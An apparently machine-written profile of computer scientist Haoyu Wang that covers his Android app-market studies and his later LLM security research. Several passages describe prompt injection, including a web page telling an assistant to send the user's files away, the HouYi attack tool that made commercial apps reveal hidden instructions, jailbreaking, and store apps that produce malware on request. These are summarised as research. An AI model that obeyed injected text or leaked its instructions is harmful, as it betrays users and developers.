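# Haoyu Wang: from mobile app security to the security of LLM ecosystems

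## Training, posts and research group

Haoyu Wang is a Chinese computer scientist and a full professor of cyber science and engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan. He studies the security of widely used software. For most of his career he has focused on mobile apps, especially Android apps and the markets that distribute them. Since 2023 he has also worked on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions, and on the stores, protocols and software around them.

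Wang's background in phone apps is relevant to AI security because much of what can go wrong with an LLM product goes wrong outside the model. An LLM app, for example, is a customised assistant that someone makes from a general LLM by adding instructions and sometimes files and outside services. Users find these assistants in LLM app stores such as OpenAI's GPT Store, whose operators have to deal with copycat products, misleading descriptions and developers who gather more data than they need. Operators of phone app markets have faced the same problems for more than a decade, and Wang had already spent years counting them when the LLM stores opened.

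He usually conducts measurement studies, in which researchers collect a large body of deployed software or market data and count what is in it. They can inspect each item using static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis means examining a program's code or text without running it. It uses few enough resources to be practical for very large collections, but it can miss code that an app downloads later and can flag code that never runs. Dynamic analysis means running the program, or talking to an LLM app, and observing what it does. This shows real behaviour, but only the behaviour that the test happens to trigger.

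Not all of this experience carries over. An ordinary program is designed to keep its instructions apart from the data it processes, but an LLM receives both as text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an LLM application treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any assistant that summarises it to send the user's files elsewhere, and the assistant might do so. Such text can come from many more places through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Developers write MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools, data or prompt templates to an AI application. A user who installs one trusts a stranger's code, much as the user of a phone app does.

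### Career

Wang received his PhD in computer science from Peking University in 2016. His earliest papers listed in the computer science bibliography dblp, under *Haoyu Wang 0001*, are two from 2013 and 2014 on making web browsers more efficient. His work shifted to security and privacy in 2015, when he and his colleagues published WuKong, a tool for finding copied apps. That year he also published a text-mining method for inferring why an app asks for a permission, for instance whether it uses the phone's location for a map or for advertising. One of his co-authors on that method was Jason Hong of Carnegie Mellon University, where Wang was a visiting doctoral student in 2014 and 2015.

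He was then an associate professor in the School of Computer Science at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) until he moved to HUST in January 2022. He was also a visiting professor at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2019. His first joint paper with Xiapu Luo of that university dates from the same year, according to dblp, and Luo has been one of his most frequent co-authors since. His first papers on blockchains also date from 2019. In them, he and his colleagues looked for copied code and security holes in smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain.

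Wang's work on AI began with mobile apps, before chatbots became popular. In 2021 he co-wrote papers on DeepPayload, an attack that plants a hidden backdoor in a neural network, and MMGuard, a method for protecting the neural networks that developers ship inside Android apps. His first paper on LLMs, a study of prompt injection, appeared in June 2023, about a year and a half after he moved to Wuhan.

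### The SECURITY PRIDE group

At HUST Wang leads the SECURITY PRIDE Research Group, whose name stands for "Security, Privacy, and Dependability in Emerging Software Systems". He gives three main lines for his recent projects:

- the security, privacy and underground market of the mobile app ecosystem;
- the security of blockchains and of "Web3", the services that run on them;
- "AI + Program Analysis, LLM Security".

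In the AI line, some work uses AI to examine programs. WaDec (2024), for example, uses an LLM to turn compiled WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run, back into readable source code. Other work looks for weaknesses in LLMs or the products around them. The three papers that Wang selects under the AI heading of his home page are all about AI as a tool for software work. One is WaDec, another presents a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in code, and the third reviews the literature on LLMs in software engineering. None is about attacking or defending an LLM. His profile on a site that hosts conference programmes, *Haoyu Wang*, lists his interests as program analysis, mobile security and blockchain security. It doesn't mention AI, perhaps because he has not updated it. Someone who read only these two pages would underestimate how much of his recent output concerns LLM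 security.

The same goes for the tools and datasets he names:

- LibRadar detects third-party libraries, the ready-made code by other developers that is packed into an app.
- WuKong detects app clones, which are apps copied from another, often with small changes, and published under a different developer's name.
- RmvDroid is a collection of Android malware with information about each app.
- CHAMP searches user comments for complaints about behaviour that market rules forbid.
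- BREWasm rewrites compiled WebAssembly programs.

WuKong and LibRadar date from Wang's years at Peking University, so the list covers his career more than the Wuhan group's work. He writes that researchers and companies have used these tools widely.

### Awards and service

Wang reports seven best-paper or distinguished-paper awards and names three. The conferences' own pages confirm those three and show how much his role differed from one to the next.

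*Mobile App Squatting* was the best student paper at The Web Conference in 2020, according to *Welcome to Taipei* (2020). App squatting means publishing an app under a name or identifier that imitates a well-known app. Queen Mary University of London, where two of the co-authors worked, calls the paper the first in-depth measurement study of the practice. Yangyu Hu of BUPT was the first of the paper's nine authors, and Wang was the second.

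*Flow2Vec* won one of seven distinguished paper awards in 2020 at OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages and software, according to *Awards* (2020) from its parent event, SPLASH. Yulei Sui of the University of Technology Sydney led the work, and Wang was the last of four authors. Flow2Vec is a code embedding method, which means it turns code into a list of numbers that a machine learning model can work with. It does this by following how values pass from one part of the program to another. SPLASH's *Flow2Vec* (2020) reports tests on 32 popular open-source projects. In sorting code by what it does, Flow2Vec improved on an earlier method, code2vec, by an average of 21.2% in precision (the share of its answers that were right) and 20.1% in recall (the share of right answers that it found). In summarising code, it improved on another method, code2seq, by 13.2% in precision and 18.8% in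 recall.

The third award came from ISSTA, a symposium on software testing and analysis, whose *Technical Papers* (2023) lists *Eunomia* as a distinguished paper. *Eunomia* deals with symbolic execution of WebAssembly. In symbolic execution, an analyst runs a program on symbols that stand for any possible input, to learn which inputs lead to which paths through the program. The number of possible paths soon becomes too large to explore, so Eunomia lets the user specify in detail which ones to search. Wang was the sixth of ten authors. Five of the ten were at Peking University, including the first, Ningyu He, and the last, Yao Guo, with whom Wang has published since 2013.

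The three papers are good evidence of his standing in software engineering and measurement, but little evidence of his work on LLMs, since none of them concerns an LLM. Only the one on app squatting is a study of apps.

Wang has been an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security* (TOPS), a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, since 2024. He also sits on programme committees, the panels of researchers who choose a conference's papers. His list for 2026 includes CCS and USENIX Security, two leading security conferences. SIGSAC's *Program Committee* also lists him for CCS 2025.

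### Collaborators

Yanjie Zhao is Wang's closest collaborator on LLM apps and their stores. According to her *About Me*, she received a bachelor's degree from BUPT in 2019 and a PhD in 2023 from Monash University in Australia, where Li Li and John Grundy supervised her. She was not Wang's doctoral student, although his home page marks her with the same "(s)" as his students. She joined HUST in March 2024 with Wang as "collaborating supervisor". They had been writing together since a 2019 paper on organising information about software repositories. Her doctoral work was largely about Android, particularly apps that break when the operating system changes. Her conference profile, *Yanjie Zhao*, still places her at HUST in 2026, with papers that year on malicious "skills" for AI agents and on testing the frameworks developers use to build agents.

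Xinyi Hou and Shenao Wang are Haoyu Wang's students. Both joined SECURITY PRIDE in September 2022, while they were undergraduates at other universities, and began graduate study at HUST a year later. Hou describes herself in *About Me* as a PhD student under Haoyu Wang. Her profile for a 2026 software engineering conference, *Xinyi Hou*, lists her at HUST and shows the group's MCP paper on the programme. Shenao Wang's *About Me* lists him as a master's student at HUST as of early 2025. Before working on LLMs, he studied malicious packages that attackers upload to the public repositories where programmers get ready-made code. That background suits the study of the LLM supply chain, which is the data, models, libraries, hubs and services used to build an LLM product.

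Zhao, Hou, Shenao Wang and Haoyu Wang wrote four of the group's main papers on LLM ecosystems. Zhao led the paper on LLM app stores, Shenao Wang led the one on the supply chain, and Hou led two, one on a dataset of GPT Store assistants and one on MCP. Haoyu Wang is listed last on all four.

Work on the models themselves has mostly involved other people. Kailong Wang, who was not Haoyu Wang's student either, has been an associate professor at HUST since 2023. He has a doctorate from the National University of Singapore and published with Haoyu Wang on malicious browser extensions before joining HUST. He researches the safety and interpretability of LLMs. Yang Liu, of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, is the last author of the 2023 prompt injection paper, which both Wangs co-authored.

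### Reading his place on a paper

In this field, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, the last author is often the head of the group behind the paper, and the corresponding author takes responsibility for it. Wang tends to be both last and corresponding author on his group's papers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case, listing Hou first and Wang last of four, with Wang's address for correspondence.

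Up to 2019, Wang was often first author on his papers, including large studies of Google Play and of the Chinese app markets. Since then, going by dblp, he has been first author on almost no papers. He now appears mainly as a supervisor and organiser of other people's research, and a finding from his group is usually mainly the work of the student or colleague listed first.

His contribution to joint papers is harder to judge. He is seventh of nine authors on the 2023 prompt injection paper, so it would be wrong to call that paper his. Even being listed last does not show how much he contributed. He is last on a 2024 study of glitch tokens, fragments of text that make an LLM behave oddly, but Kailong Wang is the corresponding author. He is also last on *Models Are Codes* (2024), about malicious code in public collections of AI models, where Zhao marks herself and Chen Wei as corresponding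 authors.

dblp distinguishes eighteen researchers named Haoyu Wang. The one most likely to be confused with the subject of this report has been a PhD candidate at Singapore Management University since 2024 and works on the safety of LLM agents. That Haoyu Wang is the first author of AgentSpec and ProbGuard, two systems for keeping agents within safe limits while they run. Readers cannot always tell the two researchers apart by a paper's topic, because both have also published on smart contracts.

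The bibliography's list for the HUST professor probably includes work by other people named Haoyu Wang. One 2021 paper on the list is about retrieving information from speech recognition output, a subject found nowhere else in his work, and has Haoyu Wang as first author at a time when he had otherwise stopped leading papers. A namesake who worked at Amazon Alexa would fit much better. An exact count from the list would therefore be unreliable, and Wang himself says only that he has published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers.

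## Studies of mobile apps and app markets

Before he worked on LLMs, Wang built tools that examine the code of Android apps and used them to measure how common various abuses were in app markets. Counting the copied apps in a large market, for example, requires an automatic way to recognise them.

### WuKong and the problem of shared code

A developer can take apart someone else's Android app, change its advertising code or add malware, then reassemble it and publish it as a new app. WuKong, which Wang and his colleagues presented at ISSTA in 2015, finds such clones by static analysis. A collection of 100,000 apps contains about five billion pairs to compare, too many for the most careful methods of the time, and faster methods made more mistakes. WuKong first compares simple summaries of all the apps, then examines the code in more detail only for those that look suspicious.

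Third-party libraries make the comparison harder. Wang and his colleagues found that libraries made up more than 60% of the code in an average app, so apps from unrelated developers can be mostly identical. Mario Linares-Vásquez and three colleagues had described the difficulty a year earlier in *Revisiting Android Reuse Studies in the Context of Code*. The build process for Android apps leaves no direct way to tell a library from code copied from another app and changed.

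The arithmetic is clearest in the version of WuKong that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) used for *Beyond Google Play*, a study of Chinese app markets. They turned each app into a list of more than 45,000 numbers, which record its calls to Android's functions and its use of Android's ways of passing messages and data between apps. The distance between apps A and B is then

distance(A, B) = Σ|Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / Σ(Aᵢ + Bᵢ)

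which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. A distance of 0.05 or less made two apps suspected clones, provided that different developers had signed them.

Suppose that a torch app and a recipe app contain the same advertising library, which makes 950 calls in each. The torch app's own code makes 20 other calls, to the camera flash, and the recipe app's own code makes 30, to a database. The two lists of calls differ by 50 and total 1,950, so the distance between them is 50/1,950, or about 0.03, and two unrelated apps look like clones. Without the library, the lists still differ by 50 but total only 50, so the distance is 1. Libraries can also hide a real clone. If a thief copies all of an app's own code but replaces its large advertising library with another, the two lists will look very different until both libraries are removed.

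WuKong therefore removes libraries before comparing apps. It finds them by clustering, or grouping pieces of code that recur across many apps, so the researchers didn't need a complete list of known libraries. They tested WuKong on more than 100,000 apps from five Chinese markets. In the 2018 study, the fine phase confirmed a suspected pair if the two apps shared more than 85% of their code segments. Neither phase shows which app came first, so Wang and colleagues assumed it was the one with more downloads and acknowledged that this would sometimes be wrong.

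### Libraries and the purpose of permissions

LibRadar (2016), by Ziang Ma, Wang and two colleagues, is a standalone tool for library detection. Most earlier studies had looked for the names of known libraries, but many developers use tools such as ProGuard that replace the names in their code with meaningless ones. LibRadar instead relies on features such as how often a piece of code calls each of Android's own functions. Developers can't rename those functions because the phone has to recognise them. The team drew its reference data from more than a million Google Play apps, according to the tool's page, *LibRadar*, and a scan takes several seconds.

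The method has two limitations. ProGuard also deletes library code that an app never uses, so the same library can produce different counts in different apps. The reference data also goes out of date. For their 2018 market study, Wang and colleagues considered LibRadar's data too old and too dependent on Google Play, so they repeated the clustering on their new collection and found 5,102 libraries in 672,052 versions. They sorted the 2,000 most important libraries by hand. Newer tools try to identify the exact version of a library, because a vulnerability may exist only in some versions. *Version-level Third-Party Library Detection in Android Applications via Class Structural Similarity* (2025) presents one such tool, SAD, which matches parts of a library by their structure and function and then compares versions.

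Wang's 2015 study with Jason Hong addressed another gap in what users know. Android permissions show them what data an app can access, but not why it does so. To infer the purpose, the researchers extracted features from the app's code, including the words in it, and used them to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. A function named "findNearbyRestaurants", for instance, suggests that an app uses location for a search. Tools that rename parts of the code remove such clues. *Understanding the Purpose of Permission Use in Mobile Apps* (2017), a longer version of the work, added a second method that uses dynamic analysis. Even a correct inference covers only what the code does on the phone, and the company that receives the location may later use it for something else.

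### Chinese app markets and Google Play

China has restricted Google's services since late 2010, so Android users there get their apps from stores run by phone makers such as Huawei, web companies such as Tencent, and smaller specialised firms. In August 2017 Wang and colleagues collected data from 16 of these markets and from Google Play. They gathered 6,267,247 listings, counting an app once for every market that carried it, and about 4.5 million app files. When their crawler found a new app in one market, it immediately searched all the others for it, so that they could compare what each offered at nearly the same moment.

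The researchers scanned the apps with VirusTotal, which runs more than 60 antivirus engines, and counted an app as malware if at least ten engines flagged it. About 2% of the Google Play apps were malware by this measure, and the share was above 10% in 11 of the 16 Chinese markets. In April 2018, the researchers checked the markets again to see which of the flagged apps were gone.

| Market | Flagged by 1 or more engines | By 10 or more | By 20 or more | Malware gone after eight months |
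|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 17.03% | 2.09% | 0.32% | 84% |
| Huawei | 57.48% | 4.71% | 0.57% | 26.92% |
| Tencent Myapp | 34.15% | 11.16% | 3.45% | 8.75% |
| PC Online | 55.93% | 24.01% | 8.37% | 0.01% |

A claim such as "a quarter of this market is malware" depends heavily on how many antivirus engines must flag an app before it counts. Huawei's market had the highest share of malware of all 17 markets when one flag was enough, but the lowest of the Chinese markets when ten were required. Google Play had a lower share than Huawei's market at every threshold, so the main comparison holds. Even wide agreement among engines can mislead, since two of the ten apps with the most flags were there only to test antivirus software.

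A less obvious weakness is that the study's search for fake apps relied on download numbers, which two markets, Xiaomi and App China, didn't publish. Wang and colleagues looked for apps with exactly the same name as a popular app but a different identifier. To exclude innocent cases, such as the many apps called "Calculator", they looked for small groups in which one app had more than a million installs and the others had 1,000 or fewer. Fake apps made up 0.03% of apps on Google Play and up to 1.89% in the Chinese markets. The researchers found none in Xiaomi or App China, probably because of the missing download numbers.

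Clones were far more common, making up about 20% of the apps in an average market and 17.8% in Google Play by WuKong's comparison. Wang and colleagues write that Google Play did better than the Chinese markets on every measure, but by their own figures four Chinese markets had a smaller share of these clones. They also looked for apps that shared an identifier but came from different developers. They examined 100 random pairs by hand, and all 100 were repackaged apps. This is good evidence that the pairs they flagged were real clones, but the check didn't measure how many they missed. For the larger group that WuKong found by comparing code, they relied on earlier tests of WuKong.

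A later check showed that the Chinese markets had removed a much smaller share of their malware than Google Play, which had removed 84%. The paper's text gives the highest Chinese removal rate as 34.51%, at Wandoujia, but its table lists 43% for the market run by the company 360. Google Play had removed 11,623 flagged apps that at least one Chinese market also carried, and more than 70% of these were still available on at least one Chinese market. Most of the Chinese markets said they inspected apps before publishing them.

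Developers can also withdraw their own apps, so removal rates are only a rough guide to how well a market's operators police it. In 2018, Wang led another study, which looked for the likely reasons why 791,138 apps had disappeared from Google Play.

The search for fake apps required an exact match, so it would have missed an imitation with one letter changed. The 2020 study *Mobile App Squatting* examined such near matches. A market operator has to search for squatting apps and cloned apps separately, because a squatting app may copy only the name and a cloned app may have a completely different one.

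### Harmful advertisements: MadDroid

An app that passes a market's inspection can still show users harmful content later, because apps load advertisements over the network while running, and static analysis cannot examine them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) built *MadDroid* to run apps, click on their advertisements and inspect the content that came back.

The researchers used six real phones because some advertising libraries detect a simulated phone and stop serving ads. MadDroid spent about two minutes on each app, starting with the parts of the screen most likely to hold an ad. It also recorded which code opened each network connection. If the code belonged to a known advertising library, MadDroid added the address to its list of advertising servers. If unknown code contacted a known server, MadDroid added that code to its list of libraries. The lists began with 52 libraries and 1,315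 servers. Within 15 rounds, the server list grew to about 3,500, which more than doubled the amount of advertising content the researchers could collect.

Of 38,553 apps that ran successfully, 2,322 (about 6%) delivered at least one harmful or deceptive advertisement. Some showed an image with a fake "close" button that opened the advertisement. Others led to malicious websites. When MadDroid clicked on advertisements, 2,545 apps downloaded directly, and at least three antivirus engines flagged 1,457 of them (57%). The researchers could not find 311 of the flagged apps in any app market, which suggests that attackers were using advertisements to get around market checks. Well-known advertising networks delivered some of the 1,822 malicious links, including 496 from StartApp's network and 267 from Google's.

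The 6% applies only to apps that at least one antivirus engine had already flagged as adware, not to Android apps in general. Liu and colleagues took half of their 40,000 apps from Google Play and half from other markets. The true share among these apps could be higher, since advertisements vary with time, place and user, and a two-minute run will miss some.

Their checks on the detectors were uneven. For fake "close" buttons, they trained an image recognition model on 2,175 pictures and tested it on 400 others, half of them deceptive. It made nine mistakes, but the researchers had made the deceptive pictures themselves by pasting crosses onto real advertisements, so the test is probably easier than the real task. They report 100% accuracy for gambling images because every flagged image contained one of their gambling keywords. The detector works by looking for those keywords, so this check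 is nearly circular. For scripts, links and apps, they relied on VirusTotal without checking by hand, and required three engines to flag an item, whereas the market study had required ten.

### What market studies can measure

This kind of study can show how common a problem was in the apps that researchers collected, but whether the same holds for the whole market depends on which apps they left out. Wang and colleagues covered only about 70% of the apps in Google Play. They also omitted the market of the phone maker Vivo, one of the ten largest in China, because it offered no web downloads. Some apps never appear in a market, and a 2024 study by Wang's group examined the underground distribution of such apps through the messaging service Telegram.

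Intent is much harder to establish. Liu and colleagues could trace a malicious link to an advertising network, but they couldn't tell whether the network was complicit or had just failed to check its customers. These studies also don't measure harm. They can't determine from download counts how many people opened an app, let alone how many lost money or data, and the markets counted downloads differently.

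The 2017 figures also can't be assumed to describe Chinese app stores today. HiApk, one of the 16 Chinese markets, had closed before the researchers' second visit.

### Other kinds of software

Wang and his colleagues later studied other places where people get software from strangers. MalWuKong (2023) searches open-source packages for malicious code. MiniScope (2025), which Shenao Wang led, uses static and dynamic analysis to look for privacy inconsistencies in mini-programs, small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. It explores their screens automatically. On blockchains, the group measured "rug pulls" (2024), in which the people behind a project abandon it after taking investors' money. The group also studied squatting on the names of NFTs, or digital certificates of ownership (2025), and squatting and cloning among LLM apps.

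At the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Chao Wang, Zhao, Haoyu Wang and one other colleague presented a study of the special privileges that customised versions of Android grant to some apps. In a 2026 paper, the group returned to advertising and tracked Android adware over a decade.

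## Experiments on language models with Yang Liu's group in Singapore

Wang's first LLM papers came from a collaboration with Yang Liu of NTU that began with Android research. In 2020 the two co-wrote a study of tools that detect third-party libraries in apps, a problem Wang had worked on with LibRadar. Xian Zhan of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University led the study. The conference programme on Researchr lists Liu at NTU and Wang at BUPT. According to dblp, a longer version followed in 2022, with Yepang Liu as an additional co-author. Yepang Liu also co-wrote the group's first LLM paper in 2023.

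Researchers in Singapore led the early LLM work. Yi Liu is first author and Gelei Deng second on *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023). Both are at NTU. Deng is first and Yi Liu second on a paper for the 2024 NDSS security conference about jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. On both papers, Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales is third, Kailong Wang of HUST is fourth, and Yang Liu is last.

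HUST's part then grew. Yuxi Li of HUST and Yi Liu contributed equally as first authors of *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). Ningke Li of HUST and Yuekang Li share first authorship of *Drowzee* (2024), on which neither Deng nor Yang Liu is an author. Kailong Wang is the corresponding author and Haoyu Wang the last author on both papers. The author lists don't show who had which idea, but Kailong Wang and Yuekang Li are on all four papers.

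These experiments are controlled tests, unlike the market studies. The researchers chose inputs, gave them to particular models or applications and compared the output with what it should have been. This let them repeat a test with one thing changed. But the failure rates depend on the chosen inputs, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would see the same failure.

### Prompt injection in commercial applications

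Prompt injection is possible because an LLM application sends the model the developer's instructions and outside text together. The developer usually writes fixed instructions with a gap for the outside text. In an example from *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defending against such attacks, the developer asks the model whether an email is trying to sell something, and the email fills the gap. Websites have long had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text a visitor types into a form runs as part of a database command.

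In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* described attacks through web pages and other material that an application retrieves. Four months later, a study by Yi Liu and colleagues left out these attacks and considered only an attacker who uses the application's ordinary input and can't see its code or hidden instructions.

They first tried known attacks on ten commercial applications, and most attempts failed. Some applications treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse, so the model wrote about an instruction instead of following it. Others accepted or displayed only text in a certain format, or timed out before the model finished its answer. The developers may not have intended any of this as a defence.

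The team then built HouYi, an automated tool that adapts its input to each application, and tested it on those ten applications and 26 more. It succeeded on 31 of the 36. Ten vendors confirmed the problem, including Notion, whose product had more than 20 million users. The researchers reported their findings to the vendors and named only the three that gave permission.

For each application, they tried to achieve five goals, such as making it write unrelated code or reveal its hidden instructions. They made five attempts at each goal, checked the results by hand, and counted the application as vulnerable if they achieved any goal. Thirteen applications revealed what appeared to be their hidden instructions. A model can invent such text when asked, so the vendor has to confirm that it is real, as happened with the writing assistant Writesonic.

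The count of 31 includes two general chatbots, which is debatable. In the trial of ten applications, the researchers had given little weight to these chatbots answering unrelated questions, because answering questions is what they are for. In the main test, they counted the same two as vulnerable for things like writing code on request, which is also close to normal chatbot use.

The researchers estimated that Parea, a free service that rewords users' questions, could lose $259.20 a day in the worst case, though nobody recorded an actual loss of that size. They assumed that abusers would make it process 90,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) a minute around the clock, at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens.

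The team took all 36 applications from one online directory and chose ones that were open to new users, so 86.1% isn't an estimate for LLM applications in general. Of the five that resisted, three ran on models specialised for one task, a fourth processed the model's output heavily before showing it, and the fifth combined an LLM with a text-to-speech model. The researchers also tried six simple defences, such as placing the user's text between two sets of instructions, and judged by manual inspection that HouYi got past all six.

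One version of the paper has two more authors than dblp lists, both from Indiana University, and places Haoyu Wang ninth of eleven.

### Glitch tokens

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Some tokens make a model behave strangely. When someone asked OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 about "The Nitrome", a game studio, it answered sensibly. When the space was removed, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model talked about curry.

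Yuxi Li and colleagues searched for glitch tokens in seven models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The models used three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total. The researchers asked each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and found 7,895 glitch tokens.

How strange these tokens are depends on the test. According to the method section, a token was flagged if a model failed any one of the three tasks, but according to the introduction, the 7,895 came from the repetition task alone. The difference matters because models process tokens, not letters, so they often struggle to spell even ordinary words or count their letters. The examples include the common German word "wurden", which Llama 2 13B repeated as "werden". On average, the flagged tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three widely used datasets. That is a high share for strange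 tokens, and it suggests that the test caught many ordinary word fragments that the models merely copied or spelled badly.

Testing every token takes hours, so the team built a faster detector, GlitchHunter. It relies on their finding that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings:

1. GlitchHunter groups tokens with similar embeddings into clusters.
2. It tests a 5% sample from each cluster.
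3. It discards the clusters whose samples contain no glitch tokens.
4. It regroups the remaining tokens and repeats the process until it has nothing more to discard.

WuKong's two-phase comparison of apps saved time in a similar way.

On eight open models, GlitchHunter took between 41 and 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token. On average, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens by the researchers' definition, but it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens in the models. A developer therefore couldn't assume that the tokens it didn't report were safe.

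### Drowzee: questions with known answers

LLMs sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Testing for it requires questions with known answers. People usually write these by hand, which is slow, and the answers go out of date. Drowzee, first posted under the name HalluVault, derives new questions from stored facts. It uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for checking relations that must hold between inputs and outputs. If a horse is bigger than a cat, for instance, a model should agree that a cat is smaller than a horse.

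Ningke Li and colleagues collected 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 people, places and other things, using Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. One of their questions concerns Dmitry Karbyshev, a Russian general, and Louis Bernacchi, an Australian physicist. In simplified form, the derivation works like this:

1. Two stored facts are that Karbyshev served in the First World War and that Bernacchi served in the First World War.
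2. A rule states that if A served in a war and B served in the same war, then A and B have a war in common.
3. A logic program applies the rule and derives the new fact that Karbyshev and Bernacchi have a war in common.
4. A template turns this into a question, "Did Karbyshev and Bernacchi take part in the same war?", and the correct answer is yes.
5. Reversing the wording, to ask whether they served only in different wars, gives a second question, to which the correct answer is no.

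The smaller Llama 2 model answered yes to the original question. But it explained that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and had fought in Ukraine. Drowzee therefore checks the explanation as well as the answer. It extracts the relations that the model states and compares them with the stored ones:

similarity = relations in both / relations in either

It does the same for the people and things in the explanation, and a score below 0.8 on either measure counts as a hallucination. This can be too strict. If a model states the four expected relations and two other true ones that are not in the stored facts for that question, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and fails.

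The researchers estimate that 99.6% of the answers they flag are hallucinations. They checked 270 cases and found all of them correctly classified. Laplace's formula for the chance that the next one will also be correct gives (270 + 1)/(270 + 2), or 99.6%. However, they had used the same 270 cases to choose the 0.8 threshold, so this isn't an independent test. They also used GPT-4 to extract relations from some complicated answers, although GPT-4 was one of the models they were testing.

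The researchers tested six models on 7,200 questions in nine subject areas: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, and two models from Mistral. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 24.7%. GPT-3.5 had a rate of 42.1%, and the highest rate was 59.8%. The researchers designed the questions to require reasoning, so these rates don't show how often the models get everyday facts wrong. They also counted "I don't know" as a correct response, so a model that always declined to answer would have had a rate of zero.

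About half of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning and about 40% from false information. The models were particularly weak on questions about time. In one case the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a list of wildfires from 2023 without most of the dates and asked whether the one in North Africa was the earliest. It answered yes because that fire came first on the list. The team could correct false facts by editing a model directly, but this worked well only for fewer than 1,000 of them.

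### Results from models since replaced

AI companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the rates describe older models. Yi Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that some of their attacks might stop working as vendors added protections and changed models.

In the glitch token study, results differed widely even between closely related models. The two sizes of Llama 2 used the same tokenizer, but only about a third of their glitch tokens overlapped. GlitchHunter found about 550 glitch tokens in the Chinese model ChatGLM-6B and about 3,700 in its successor, ChatGLM2-6B, though the successor's vocabulary was half as large. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and the newer version isn't always better.

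The methods have stayed useful longer than the measured results. A tester can run Drowzee again on a new model with updated facts, and in February 2025 most of the same team posted an extension that handles reasoning about time. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites both. Wang was also last author of GlitchProber (2024), another system for detecting glitch tokens and reducing their effects. Other researchers have continued this work, and *GlitchPatch* (October 2026) is about repairing glitch tokens in models without retraining them.

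Prompt injection also remained an active research problem. In September 2025, Wang and five others posted a study of prompt injection in AI coding editors, which can take actions on a programmer's computer as well as write text. In December, *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) examined ways to recognise such attacks. Its review of earlier work wrongly credits HouYi to *Not what you've signed up for*.

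## Studies of LLM app stores and the Model Context Protocol

In August 2023, Hou, Zhao, Wang and seven colleagues posted a review of research on LLMs in software engineering. The final version covers 395 papers from 2017 to early 2024. The group then turned to LLM app stores, where people publish and find LLM products. In *LLM App Store Analysis*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) argued that these stores needed the same scrutiny that phone app markets had received. They proposed collecting data from the stores, examining its security and privacy, and then studying the market as a whole. They reported that OpenAI's GPT Store alone already held more than three million apps.

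### The app store study

Hou, Zhao and Wang carried out much of the security part of that plan in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Over five months, they collected data on 786,036 apps from six stores: GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Cici and Character.AI.

Users can read an LLM app's public description but often can't see its instructions. The researchers treated the instructions as the app's source code, so their static analysis consisted mostly of reading text. They sorted the problems into three layers:

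- **Abusive potential** (16,376 apps, or 2.1%) covers misleading descriptions, excessive data collection and developers with suspicious web addresses.
- **Malicious intent** (15,996 apps, or 2.0%) covers instructions with harmful content.
- **Backdoors** (616 apps, or 0.08%) covers apps that produced material such as malware or phishing emails on request. In the first version of the paper, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) called this layer "exploitable vulnerabilities".

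To find misleading descriptions, they had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, rate how well each description matched the instructions. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and they flagged any description that scored below 0.6.

They used two detectors to find malicious intent. One looked for words from ToxicDict, a dictionary of 31,783 words in eight languages, and flagged instructions with at least two of them. The researchers took words from store policies and public lists, then used GPT-4o to add more and translate them. The other detector, again Llama 3 8B, scored the instructions from 0 to 1 in each of 14 categories, such as hate, gambling and sexual content. It flagged an app if the scores added up to about 0.6 or more, so several mild scores could be enough. Unlike a word list, a language model can often distinguish an order to write violent content from an order to avoid it.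 Each detector flagged more than 23,000 apps, and the researchers counted only the 15,996 that both flagged.

They used dynamic analysis for the backdoor layer. From the 31,494 apps that either detector had flagged, they used keywords to select those related to five kinds of attack. They then asked these apps for harmful material in plain requests, without jailbreaking, using five prompts for each kind of attack and trying each prompt up to three times. The researchers tested any resulting code in isolation and asked three volunteers to judge whether the written material was believable.

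### How far the percentages can be trusted

The researchers had instructions for only 57,317 apps, or 7.29% of the collection. Among these, the share with malicious intent was 27.91%, not 2%.

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with instructions | Malicious intent, as a share of apps with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.19% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.28% |
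| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.32% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | not testable |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.78% |

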